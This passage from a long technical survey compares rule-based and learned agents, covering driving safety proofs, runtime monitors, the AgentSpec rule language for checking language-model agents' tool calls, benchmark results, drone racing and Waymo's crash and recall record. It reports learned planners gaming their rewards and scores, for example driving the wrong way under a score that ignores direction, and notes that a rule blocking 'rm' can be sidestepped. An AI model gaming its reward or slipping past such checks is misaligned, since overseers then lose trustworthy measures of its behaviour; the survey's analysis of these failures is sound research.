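Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list worn or overheated brakes, wet surfaces, hills and bends among the things that reduce braking on real roads. They also note that the owner of the car in front may have fitted better brakes or tyres.

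They also found that the formula itself can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, because it compares only their final positions. If the braking figures in the example are swapped, so that the car behind brakes at 8 m/s² and the car in front at 4 m/s², the formula gives 1.25 metres. But the car behind is faster for the first two and a half seconds and gains 7.5 metres, so it hits the car in front. The original proof assumes that the car behind has the weaker brakes, and Strauss and Mitsch list this among their preconditions. Koopman and colleagues supply an extended formula for when the car behind has the stronger brakes.

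A runtime monitor can check whether the proof's assumptions still hold. Strauss and Mitsch generate one from their model. It tests whether the model allows the change between two successive measurements. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², the test fails. But the warning comes only after the braking has begun, when there may no longer be enough room.

### The price of caution

Designers can make the assumptions safer by choosing more pessimistic numbers. If the car in front could stop instantly, the minimum distance in the example would be 81.5 metres. If ice also limited the rear car's braking to 1 m/s², the minimum would be 263 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that treating every car ahead as stationary would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set reasonable values. Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want a car that always allowed for the worst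 conditions.

An alternative is to divide driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and prove a safe following distance for each. This lets the car follow more closely when conditions are good. But the proof applies only if the car has identified the right category, which it can do only with some probability.

Frequent switching is also a problem. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies sudden changes between controllers as a main difficulty of Simplex, and combines their commands in changing proportions instead of switching. But the fallback's safety argument doesn't cover a mixture of the two commands, so the mixture needs its own. The decision module also needs a rule for handing control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it hands control back once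 the system is safe and stable.

The experiments with shields show that a shield can intervene without making an agent worse at its task. A shield based on an accurate model blocks mostly bad options, and in most of the experiments this sped up learning. Performance suffers when the model is pessimistic, because the shield then blocks good options too. Designers who cannot measure friction or predict other drivers have to accept either some loss of performance or a weaker guarantee.

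### A learned driver with a separate check

Waymo's robotaxis combine a learned driver with an on-board check. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that a generative model proposes trajectories and a separate validation layer verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop". Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of on-board software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate and that relying on a single one is risky.

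Waymo's design differs somewhat from Simplex. Waymo calls the validation layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. The argument that a small proved program protects a large unproved one doesn't apply to a check that is itself partly learned, so the check needs its own evidence. Waymo's posts describe the design but include no theorem about it.

The check may also miss what the driver misses. According to the 2025 post, the foundation model behind the driver turns sensor data into objects, generates trajectories and produces signals for validating them. If the model doesn't recognise a barrier and the check relies on the model's list of objects, it will approve a path through the barrier. The shield in Seaquest avoided this problem artificially, by receiving the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator, while the agent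 had only the picture on the screen.

A separate sensor helps if its errors are independent of the driver's. If two systems each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If both use the same perception, they still miss one in 1,000. Two different sensors usually fall in between, because fog or an unusual object can affect both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent subsystems for detecting any object, so the independence of their errors is another assumption to test.

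Events in November 2026 show how much information a check can need. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A path through a closed lane breaks a traffic law even if it stays within every speed and braking limit, and a check can detect the violation only if its input includes the lane closure. These reports don't establish whether the fault lay in perception, in the driver or in the check.

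### Rules for language-model agents

Software can also inspect a language-model agent's tool calls before they run. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the agent might one day pick a colleague with the same name. The rule works like this:

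- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Condition: the recipient is not a family member.
- Response: ask the user to confirm.

The system can also stop, carry out a specified action instead, or have the language model examine its own plan. The last option returns the decision to the learned part.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. The rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code from running, prevented all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and kept driverless cars within the law in every scenario tested. The checks took milliseconds. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. For the household robots, 95.56% of the actions o1's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. o1's driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

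These are good results for a method that uses so few resources, but tests don't prove that the rules will always work. The difficult part of a rule is often its condition. The transfer rule works only if the software that decides who counts as a "family member" identifies the right Bob. A rule against destructive commands may check for "rm", which deletes files on many computers, but a program can delete files without using that command.

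AgentSpec also has no model of what could happen next. It checks the proposed action together with what the agent has done so far, whereas a shield blocks any action after which the environment could force a violation. For example, deleting an old backup may pass every rule and still leave the user unable to recover when a disk fails the next day. Designers can calculate such consequences for a tank or a robot facing a wall, but nobody has a comparable model for an agent with access to email, files and the web.

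### Tasks without a safe fallback

Simplex needs a fallback that works from every recoverable state. A ground robot can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks in which such an aircraft circles in clear airspace or a spacecraft moves to a safe orbit. The 2026 paper on regions of attraction mentions designs with several fallbacks, which can cover more situations than a single fallback can.

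Sometimes a car has no safe action available. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a multi-lane road with other cars on every side. If one of them swerves into it, the car in the middle can't prevent a crash. It could rule out this situation only by staying parked. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore guarantees only that a car won't cause a crash, provided the model's assumptions hold.

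Software agents are easy to stop, but stopping can do harm. An agent that halts after withdrawing money from one account and before depositing it in another leaves the transfer half finished. A database can reverse the withdrawal if its designers planned for this. Nobody can undo an email once a stranger has read it, so a rule has to block the email beforehand or require a person's approval, and that person may approve it by mistake.

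## Experiments that compare rule-based and learned agents

A proof can establish that an agent meets a requirement, but not that it performs better than another agent. To compare agents, researchers give them the same task and score the results. Rule-based and learned agents have competed directly in simulated driving and in drone racing. Language-model agents have few rule-based competitors, so researchers repeat each task many times and count how often the agent succeeds.

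### Two ways to score a driver

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares planners, the parts of driving systems that decide where the car goes next. The comparison uses nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. nuPlan gives each planner a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, so the comparison does not test perception. The test set, Val14, has 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each.

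There are two kinds of score, both from 0 to 100:

- For the open-loop score, the simulator replays the recording, and the planner only predicts the car's path for the next eight seconds. The score measures how closely the prediction matches what the human driver did.
- For the closed-loop score, the planner drives the simulated car, so each decision changes the situation it faces next. The score combines progress, comfort, speed and distance from danger. It usually drops to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

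The closed-loop figures here are from the version in which other cars react to the planner's car:

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 92 |

IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is a car-following rule that was over twenty years old at the time. It follows the centre of a lane and sets the car's acceleration to

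a(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²),

where v is the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s\* a safety margin. On an empty road the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks towards s\*, the last term cancels the acceleration and then makes the car brake.

Dauner and colleagues' PDM-Closed uses IDM to generate 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each path for four seconds, assuming all other road users keep their current speed and direction, and picks the one with the best score. If that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

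The open-loop and closed-loop scores differ partly because there is more than one good way to drive. In one scenario, IDM took a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road, so it got a low open-loop score and a high closed-loop score. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly but drove off the road when it had control.

Errors accumulate only in closed loop. Suppose a learned planner drifts ten centimetres to the left every second. In open loop, each prediction starts from the recorded position, so the error after one second is always ten centimetres. In closed loop, the car is 1.5 metres off after 15 seconds. Human drivers rarely drift that far, so the planner's training data contains few examples of how to recover. The planner's own driving has caused a distribution shift. IDM avoids this problem because its formula works from any position on the lane.

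PDM-Open had the highest open-loop score in the table, although its only inputs were the centre of the lane and the car's own recent motion. Because it had no information about other cars, its result shows that the open-loop score depends little on how a planner responds to traffic.

Dauner and colleagues also built a hybrid that scored 84 in open loop and 92 in closed loop, and an early version of it won the 2023 nuPlan competition. Its learned network adjusts only the part of PDM-Closed's path that is more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's steering uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so the network improves the prediction without affecting the driving.

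### Learned planners since 2023

Learned planners have since overtaken PDM-Closed. The next table gives closed-loop scores on Val14 with reactive traffic and on interPlan, a set of 80 scenarios with rarer situations such as construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers. Most of the figures come from a comparison in *TerraZero* (2026).

| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.1 | 42 |
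| SPDM, 15 candidates | rules | 92.3 | 42.0 |
| SPDM, 60 candidates | rules | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 82.7 | 25.8 |
| FlowDrive | imitation | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| FlowDrive with rule-based selection | hybrid | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | hybrid | 94.2 | 54.1 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 90.6 | – |
| Gigaflow | reinforcement learning | 93.8 | – |
| TerraZero | reinforcement learning | 94.2 | 70.9 |

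Planners that imitate human drivers still depend on rules for their best results. Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive turn random noise step by step into a path a human might drive. FlowDrive scores almost eight points higher on Val14 when a rule-based program selects among its paths. A newer diffusion planner, *ExecDiffuser* (2026), averages 85.6 over six nuPlan tests, about a point above PDM-Closed, but scores only 38.4 on interPlan.

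Imitation planners also score lower when traffic reacts to them. Diffusion Planner scores about 90 on Val14 when the other cars replay their recorded paths. *DriveMLP* (2026) suggests that such planners learn patterns in other cars' movements that predict the right action only in the recordings. For example, a car at a junction may have slowed down because the recorded driver was about to pull out. In reactive traffic, the car responds to what the planner does, so it may not slow down.

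Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because the planner trains in closed loop, where its own mistakes affect the situations it faces next. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner this way with a simple reward, and at the time it was the best learned planner they knew of on nuPlan. Gigaflow and TerraZero learned by self-play, in which copies of one network drive many of the cars. TerraZero uses no rule-based planner when it drives, which shows that a learned planner can reach the top of these tests without one.

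TerraZero learned from many rules that people wrote. Its reward has separate terms for different aspects of driving, including collisions, leaving the road and comfort, and some of the cars it trained among used IDM or a planner like PDM-Closed. Its training scenes also included traffic cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, so it had trained on situations like those in interPlan, which were rare for most planners. A high score on interPlan shows that training on such scenes works, but it is little evidence of how well a planner would handle situations that nobody thought to simulate.

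The rule-based planners' results on interPlan also depend on design choices. SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed, gains over 20 points on interPlan by considering 60 candidate paths instead of 15, but loses less than one point on Val14. *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that results on tests of rare situations partly reflect PDM-Closed's fixed choice of lanes, and presents a planner that replans more flexibly and outperforms PDM-Closed.

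Mosaic (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lets PDM-Closed and FlowDrive each propose a path, rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds, and picks the better one if both pass. If it rejects both, the car brakes. Each planner in its original form caused 25 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios. Together they caused 40 without any check and 16 with Mosaic's check, which is stricter than the planners' own. With Mosaic's check, PDM-Closed alone caused 17 and FlowDrive alone caused 15. So the check accounts for the gain in safety, while choosing between two planners improves the overall score.

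### Other traffic and other scores

IDM controls the other cars in nuPlan's reactive tests. The benchmark's paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), acknowledges that this may favour planners that also use IDM. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced IDM with a learned model that behaves more like recorded traffic. Diffusion Planner then overtook PDM-Closed on a set of difficult scenarios, rising from 68.8 to 75.7 while PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3. PDM-Closed stayed ahead on randomly chosen scenarios, by 90.6 to 88.5.

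The learned traffic is probably a fairer test than IDM traffic, because a replay of the human driver's own path scored 85.9 with it on the difficult scenarios and only 68.8 with IDM traffic. However, those scenarios came from a set that other researchers had chosen because PDM-Closed did badly on them. Traffic that resembles the recordings may also help planners that learned to imitate them. Peng and colleagues did not test any self-play planners.

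Planners can also improve their scores without driving better. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, whose original score gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. The researchers built 42 pairs of paths that were almost identical in everything that counted towards the score, but one path in each pair went the wrong way for an average of 8.8 metres. The average difference in score was 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When developers trained the ReCogDrive planner to maximise the score, its score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but it kept to the correct direction less often and its planned paths became much more jagged. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both the score and most of the other measures, so optimising a score does not always have this effect.

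A reward is a kind of specification, and a learned agent will exploit its gaps. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes planners trained for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, that exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to give way. Rule-based planners can also fit a test too closely. PDM-Closed chooses among candidate trajectories using a formula much like the nuPlan benchmark's score.

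### Planning with imperfect perception

In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) replaced only the planner in UniAD, a learned system that drives from camera images, with each of 16 standard textbook methods. The replacements used the same detected objects and road areas as UniAD's planner and sent their output to the same controller, so any difference in driving came from the planner. The tests covered 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates realistic camera images.

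Nine of the 16 planners scored higher than UniAD's, and the other seven scored lower. The best one searches for a drivable path around obstacles, then optimises the car's speed and steering along it. It scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with UniAD's 32.0. The second best scored 41.0, and Look had not tuned any of the 16 on HUGSIM, so it is less likely that the best one did well only by luck.

UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner did so in 13. Neither planner did better than the other when another car steered straight at it. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs altogether. In 31 of those runs, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so faulty planning must have contributed to those crashes. The other 151 could be due to perception, planning or an unavoidable situation.

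Look's result shows that a learned planner can perform worse than a textbook method, and that researchers who compare learned planners only with each other may not notice. It doesn't show that hand-written planners are better than learned ones in general, because UniAD dates from 2023 and a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

### Racing drones

Racing drones must fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a neural network trained by reinforcement learning with two methods from optimal control, both of which use written equations for the drone's motion. Trajectory tracking calculates the fastest possible flight in advance, then tries to keep the drone at the planned position at every moment. Contouring control follows a path but chooses the drone's speed during the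 flight.

All three methods used the same simple model of the drone for planning or training. The researchers then tested them in a simulator with that model, in a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. These were the average lap times and success rates:

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
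| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was fastest when the model was nearly accurate but useless when it was wrong. The fastest possible flight uses all the available thrust, so the drone has none left to correct a deviation. Earlier researchers had achieved a 100% success rate with this method by planning for less thrust than the drone had, but a lap then took 6.12 seconds.

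Song and colleagues considered two explanations for the network's success. One was that reinforcement learning is better at optimising. To test this, they trained a network to track the same trajectory as the optimal controller. The network tracked it less accurately than the controller did and also failed with the realistic model, so they rejected this explanation.

The other explanation was that reinforcement learning had a better objective. The successful network's reward at each step was the reduction in the drone's distance from the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation. When Song and colleagues trained networks on both objectives with the same algorithm, only the one rewarded for progress coped with the realistic model. If the drone is blown off course, a network rewarded for progress can look for a new way to the gate, whereas a tracking controller tries to return to a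 plan that may no longer be possible.

This explanation suggests that a written controller with the same objective should also do well. Standard optimal control can't use this objective because it changes abruptly at each gate. *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (Zhao, Guan and Li, 2025) instead uses a controller that simulates thousands of random variations of its planned commands and averages them, giving the best ones the most weight. On a small real track, this controller took 6.56 seconds when it maximized progress towards the gates and 7.13 seconds when it followed a path, but a conventional contouring controller took 5.84 seconds. In simulation, maximizing progress was faster than following a path on only one of three tracks. So written controllers can use the objective too, but it doesn't explain all the differences in speed.

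Optimal control has also become as reliable as learned control. *MPCC++* (2024) adds constraints that keep the drone clear of the gates' edges and ensure that it always has a feasible plan for the next step, much as a Simplex design keeps the system in recoverable states. It also corrects its model of the drone's motion for effects such as air resistance. In real flights it matched the lap times of the best learned controller and succeeded every time.

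Song and colleagues' drone relied on external cameras that measured its position almost perfectly. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a race in Abu Dhabi using only its own camera and motion sensors, beating the other AI teams and three human world champions. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes its controller, a neural network with just three layers of 64 nodes. The team had trained several networks, and the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable one succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights, and most of its failures were due to hardware or to work still in progress.

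The simulator predicted the networks' real lap times well but not how often the drone would crash. In simulation, every network succeeded about 90% of the time. Some real crashes happened because the drone estimated its position incorrectly from the camera images, and the simulator did not model these errors accurately. A simulator can therefore predict average performance well without predicting how often failures occur.

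### The same task many times

Language-model agents can give different results on the same task, because of random draws, rounding and changes in their surroundings. The usual measure of this is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of a task. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ.

If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that real runs are often not independent. For example, an unreliable web service could make several runs fail together.

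Benchmarks average pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, over many tasks, so the score depends on how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of ten tasks, while another always succeeds on nine and always fails on the tenth. Both succeed in 90% of single runs, but the first agent's pass^8 is 43% and the second's is 90%. The second agent is easier to use because people can learn which task not to give it.

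According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of a shop's customer-service tasks in one run, but only 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest share of tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded (pass^20), at 47.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second with 46.9%, although it ranked fifth on single runs, with 58.3%. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Kimi-K3 might therefore suit a developer who can check every result and discard the bad ones, but it would be a poor choice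 for unchecked work.

Smaller studies from autumn 2026 found similar gaps. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) used 17 engineering simulation tasks. On these, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs and a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five.

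Repeating a test under the same conditions measures an agent's consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as one of four parts of reliability, along with how well the agent copes with changed conditions, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. A fully deterministic agent in an unchanging environment would pass a task either every time or never, so repeating the test would reveal nothing new.

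### Lower scores and stronger assurance

These experiments measure average performance and the effects of changes the researchers chose to make, but they provide much weaker evidence about rare failures. Suppose a planner completed all 1,118 Val14 scenarios without a collision. If p is its chance of a collision per scenario, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1118, which is below 5% only if p is more than about 0.27%. So even if the scenarios were drawn at random from real traffic, a perfect result would still be consistent with one collision in every 370 scenarios, or about one every hour and a half of driving. Showing that the rate is much lower requires far more driving, which is one reason companies drive millions of miles on real roads.

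A rule-based agent can score lower than a learned one and still be easier to assure. The rule-based car in the previous section keeps 56.5 metres behind the car in front at 72 km/h. Other drivers will keep moving into the gap, and the car has to drop back each time. A learned driver that has learned to follow at 30 metres will make better progress and score higher. If the car in front brakes as hard as it can in only one scenario in 10,000, a test of 1,118 scenarios has an 89% chance of including no such case. The learned driver may therefore have a perfect record, but only the rule-based car has a proof that covers the hard stop, under stated assumptions about brakes and response time.

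PDM-Closed is rule-based but comes with no such proof, and it assumes that other road users keep their speed and direction, which is often false. But an engineer can find that assumption in the program, work out when it fails and replace it. Le Large and colleagues traced four of Mosaic's 16 remaining collisions to this forecast and to noisy data about other road users. They attributed the other 12 to faults in the benchmark, such as scenarios in which a collision was unavoidable from the start.

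TerraZero's network has about 3.5 million parameters and contains no explicit assumptions about how other drivers will behave. The Delft drone's network, by contrast, has fewer hidden nodes than the ACAS Xu networks, so verification tools could probably prove some properties of its commands. Such a proof would assume that the drone's estimate of its own position is correct, but errors in that estimate caused some of the real crashes.

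## The record of systems in service

Machines in service run for far longer than any experiment and meet situations that nobody thought to simulate, so their record is the most direct evidence of how safe they are. This evidence builds up slowly because the worst failures are rare.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a machine fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for n hours without a failure is

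e^(−λn).

This chance is below 5% if λ is more than (ln 20)/n, or about 3/n. So if the machine has run for n hours without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n per hour. The same rule works for miles or test scenarios. For the 1,118 scenarios of the nuPlan test, 3/1,118 gives the limit of 0.27% from the previous section. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

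Aircraft designers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by operation alone would require running a flight computer for three billion hours without failure, which is about 340,000 years. Even with a thousand identical computers running at once, this would take about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argue that no statistical method avoids this problem. One shortcut is to record how the time between failures grows as programmers fix bugs, and extrapolate, but they found that this still needs far too much testing. Another is to run two separately written programs, so that one still works if the other fails. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But the failures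 may not be independent, because the programmers may have misunderstood the same requirement. Testing for independence at this level means waiting for double failures, which again takes billions of hours.

Littlewood also concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". For example, if all failure rates seem equally likely at the start, a program that has run for n hours without failing has a chance of n/(n + t) of running for another t hours without failing. A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has a 50% chance of getting through a second year.

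These limits apply equally to rule-based and learned agents, because the formulas don't depend on how an agent chooses its actions. A proof, by contrast, covers any number of hours of operation, provided its assumptions still hold.

### Road deaths and software updates

Road safety is an easier target because people crash fairly often. Driving in the United States kills about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse, a figure that *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made well known. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

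A fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers would take even more driving, up to hundreds of billions of miles by Kalra and Paddock's estimates. They conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to the company's web page *Safety Impact*. Waymo still doesn't report deaths as a separate category, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that such a result will take a billion miles.

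The 3/n rule also assumes that all n miles were driven by the same system, but each software update creates a different one. Suppose a fleet drives five million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks, so that each version drives 20 million miles. Even if a version causes no deaths, the rule gives an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

Mileage from an earlier software version is still evidence about a new one if the two behave much alike. The strength of that evidence is a matter of judgement, and retraining a network may change every weight. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, arguing that splitting them into smaller groups would weaken the statistics. It evaluates each new version separately before release. The operator of Line 14 of the Paris Métro says the line's proved software has never needed modification,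 so its whole service record would apply to the current version.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Nonfatal crashes are common enough to compare. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

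The main difficulty was deciding what to count. People report only about half of all crashes to the police, but companies with driverless cars had to report any contact, even when a car scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 company reports. After removing duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify, they had 736 crashes on public roads. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

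| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 222 billion | |
| All crashes, per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower |
| Hit the car in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

With 95% confidence, the overall crash rate was between 60% and 75% lower. This range accounts for chance but not for errors of judgement in reading the reports. Some of the detailed results are much less certain. The difference in being hit from behind could be due to chance, and three crashes with cyclists are too few to compare. None of Waymo's crashes was fatal, but human drivers in these areas would also have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

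Waymo's own figures cover more than five times as many miles. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% reduction means about three crashes instead of 58, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the comparison group. These are the rates of injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco:

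| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is five times higher than the IIHS figure. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The IIHS figure is an average for a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Even in the comparison least favourable to Waymo, 0.67 against 1.27, its rate is 47% lower.

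Waymo's improvement over human drivers is smallest in rear-end crashes. Its cars were in 88 that caused injuries, where human drivers would have had 169. In the IIHS study, Waymo's car was the one behind in only two of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, which suggests that the other driver usually hit Waymo's car. Sudden braking by the robotaxi could still have contributed to some of these crashes.

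Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over more than 25 million miles, in which its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Claims and police reports miss different things, so the agreement between them is more convincing, although Waymo took part in the insurance study too.

Critics mostly object that people stretch these results too far. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper's (2026) feature for Bloomberg, answers "We Don't Know" in its headline. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat the average without being safe. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people who could be injured. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety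 claims.

The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. The newsletter writer Andrew Miller rejects this claim. By Waymo's figures, it could be true only if the for-hire cars had fewer than one such crash per 90 million miles, or if the two counts used different definitions.

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is strong for city streets in the places studied. But it covers the whole service, which includes an on-board check of each planned path and remote staff who advise the car in confusing situations. It does not compare learned driving with rule-based driving.

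### School buses and closed lanes

In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing and their stop arms out. Waymo updated the software and issued a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software change. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 3,067. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the new software was fully in place.

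Closed freeways caused a similar problem. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven into closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that the software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. California banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November after similar incidents. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then stopped using freeways in every city.

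Two recalls followed. Waymo already had a software update in place for the one involving police hand signals, according to a report cited in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo was still working on a fix for the one involving closed lanes.

None of this shows up in the crash rates. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus problem or the closed lanes, and its safety figures exclude freeways, as does the IIHS study. A fleet can therefore have an excellent crash record and still repeatedly break a rule that is easy to state:

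□(school bus stopped with lights flashing ⟹ ¬pass).

These incidents also show that a repair can be hard to confirm. When Remote Agent deadlocked in space, engineers found the missing critical section within a day and knew exactly what to change. Waymo has not published a comparable explanation of why its robotaxis kept passing school buses after the update.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Hand-written rules have caused much worse accidents. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal tail. It depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing:

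□((angle reading high ∧ flaps up ∧ autopilot off) ⟹ push nose down).

The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. It could turn the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. If the pilots corrected this with the switches on their control columns, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

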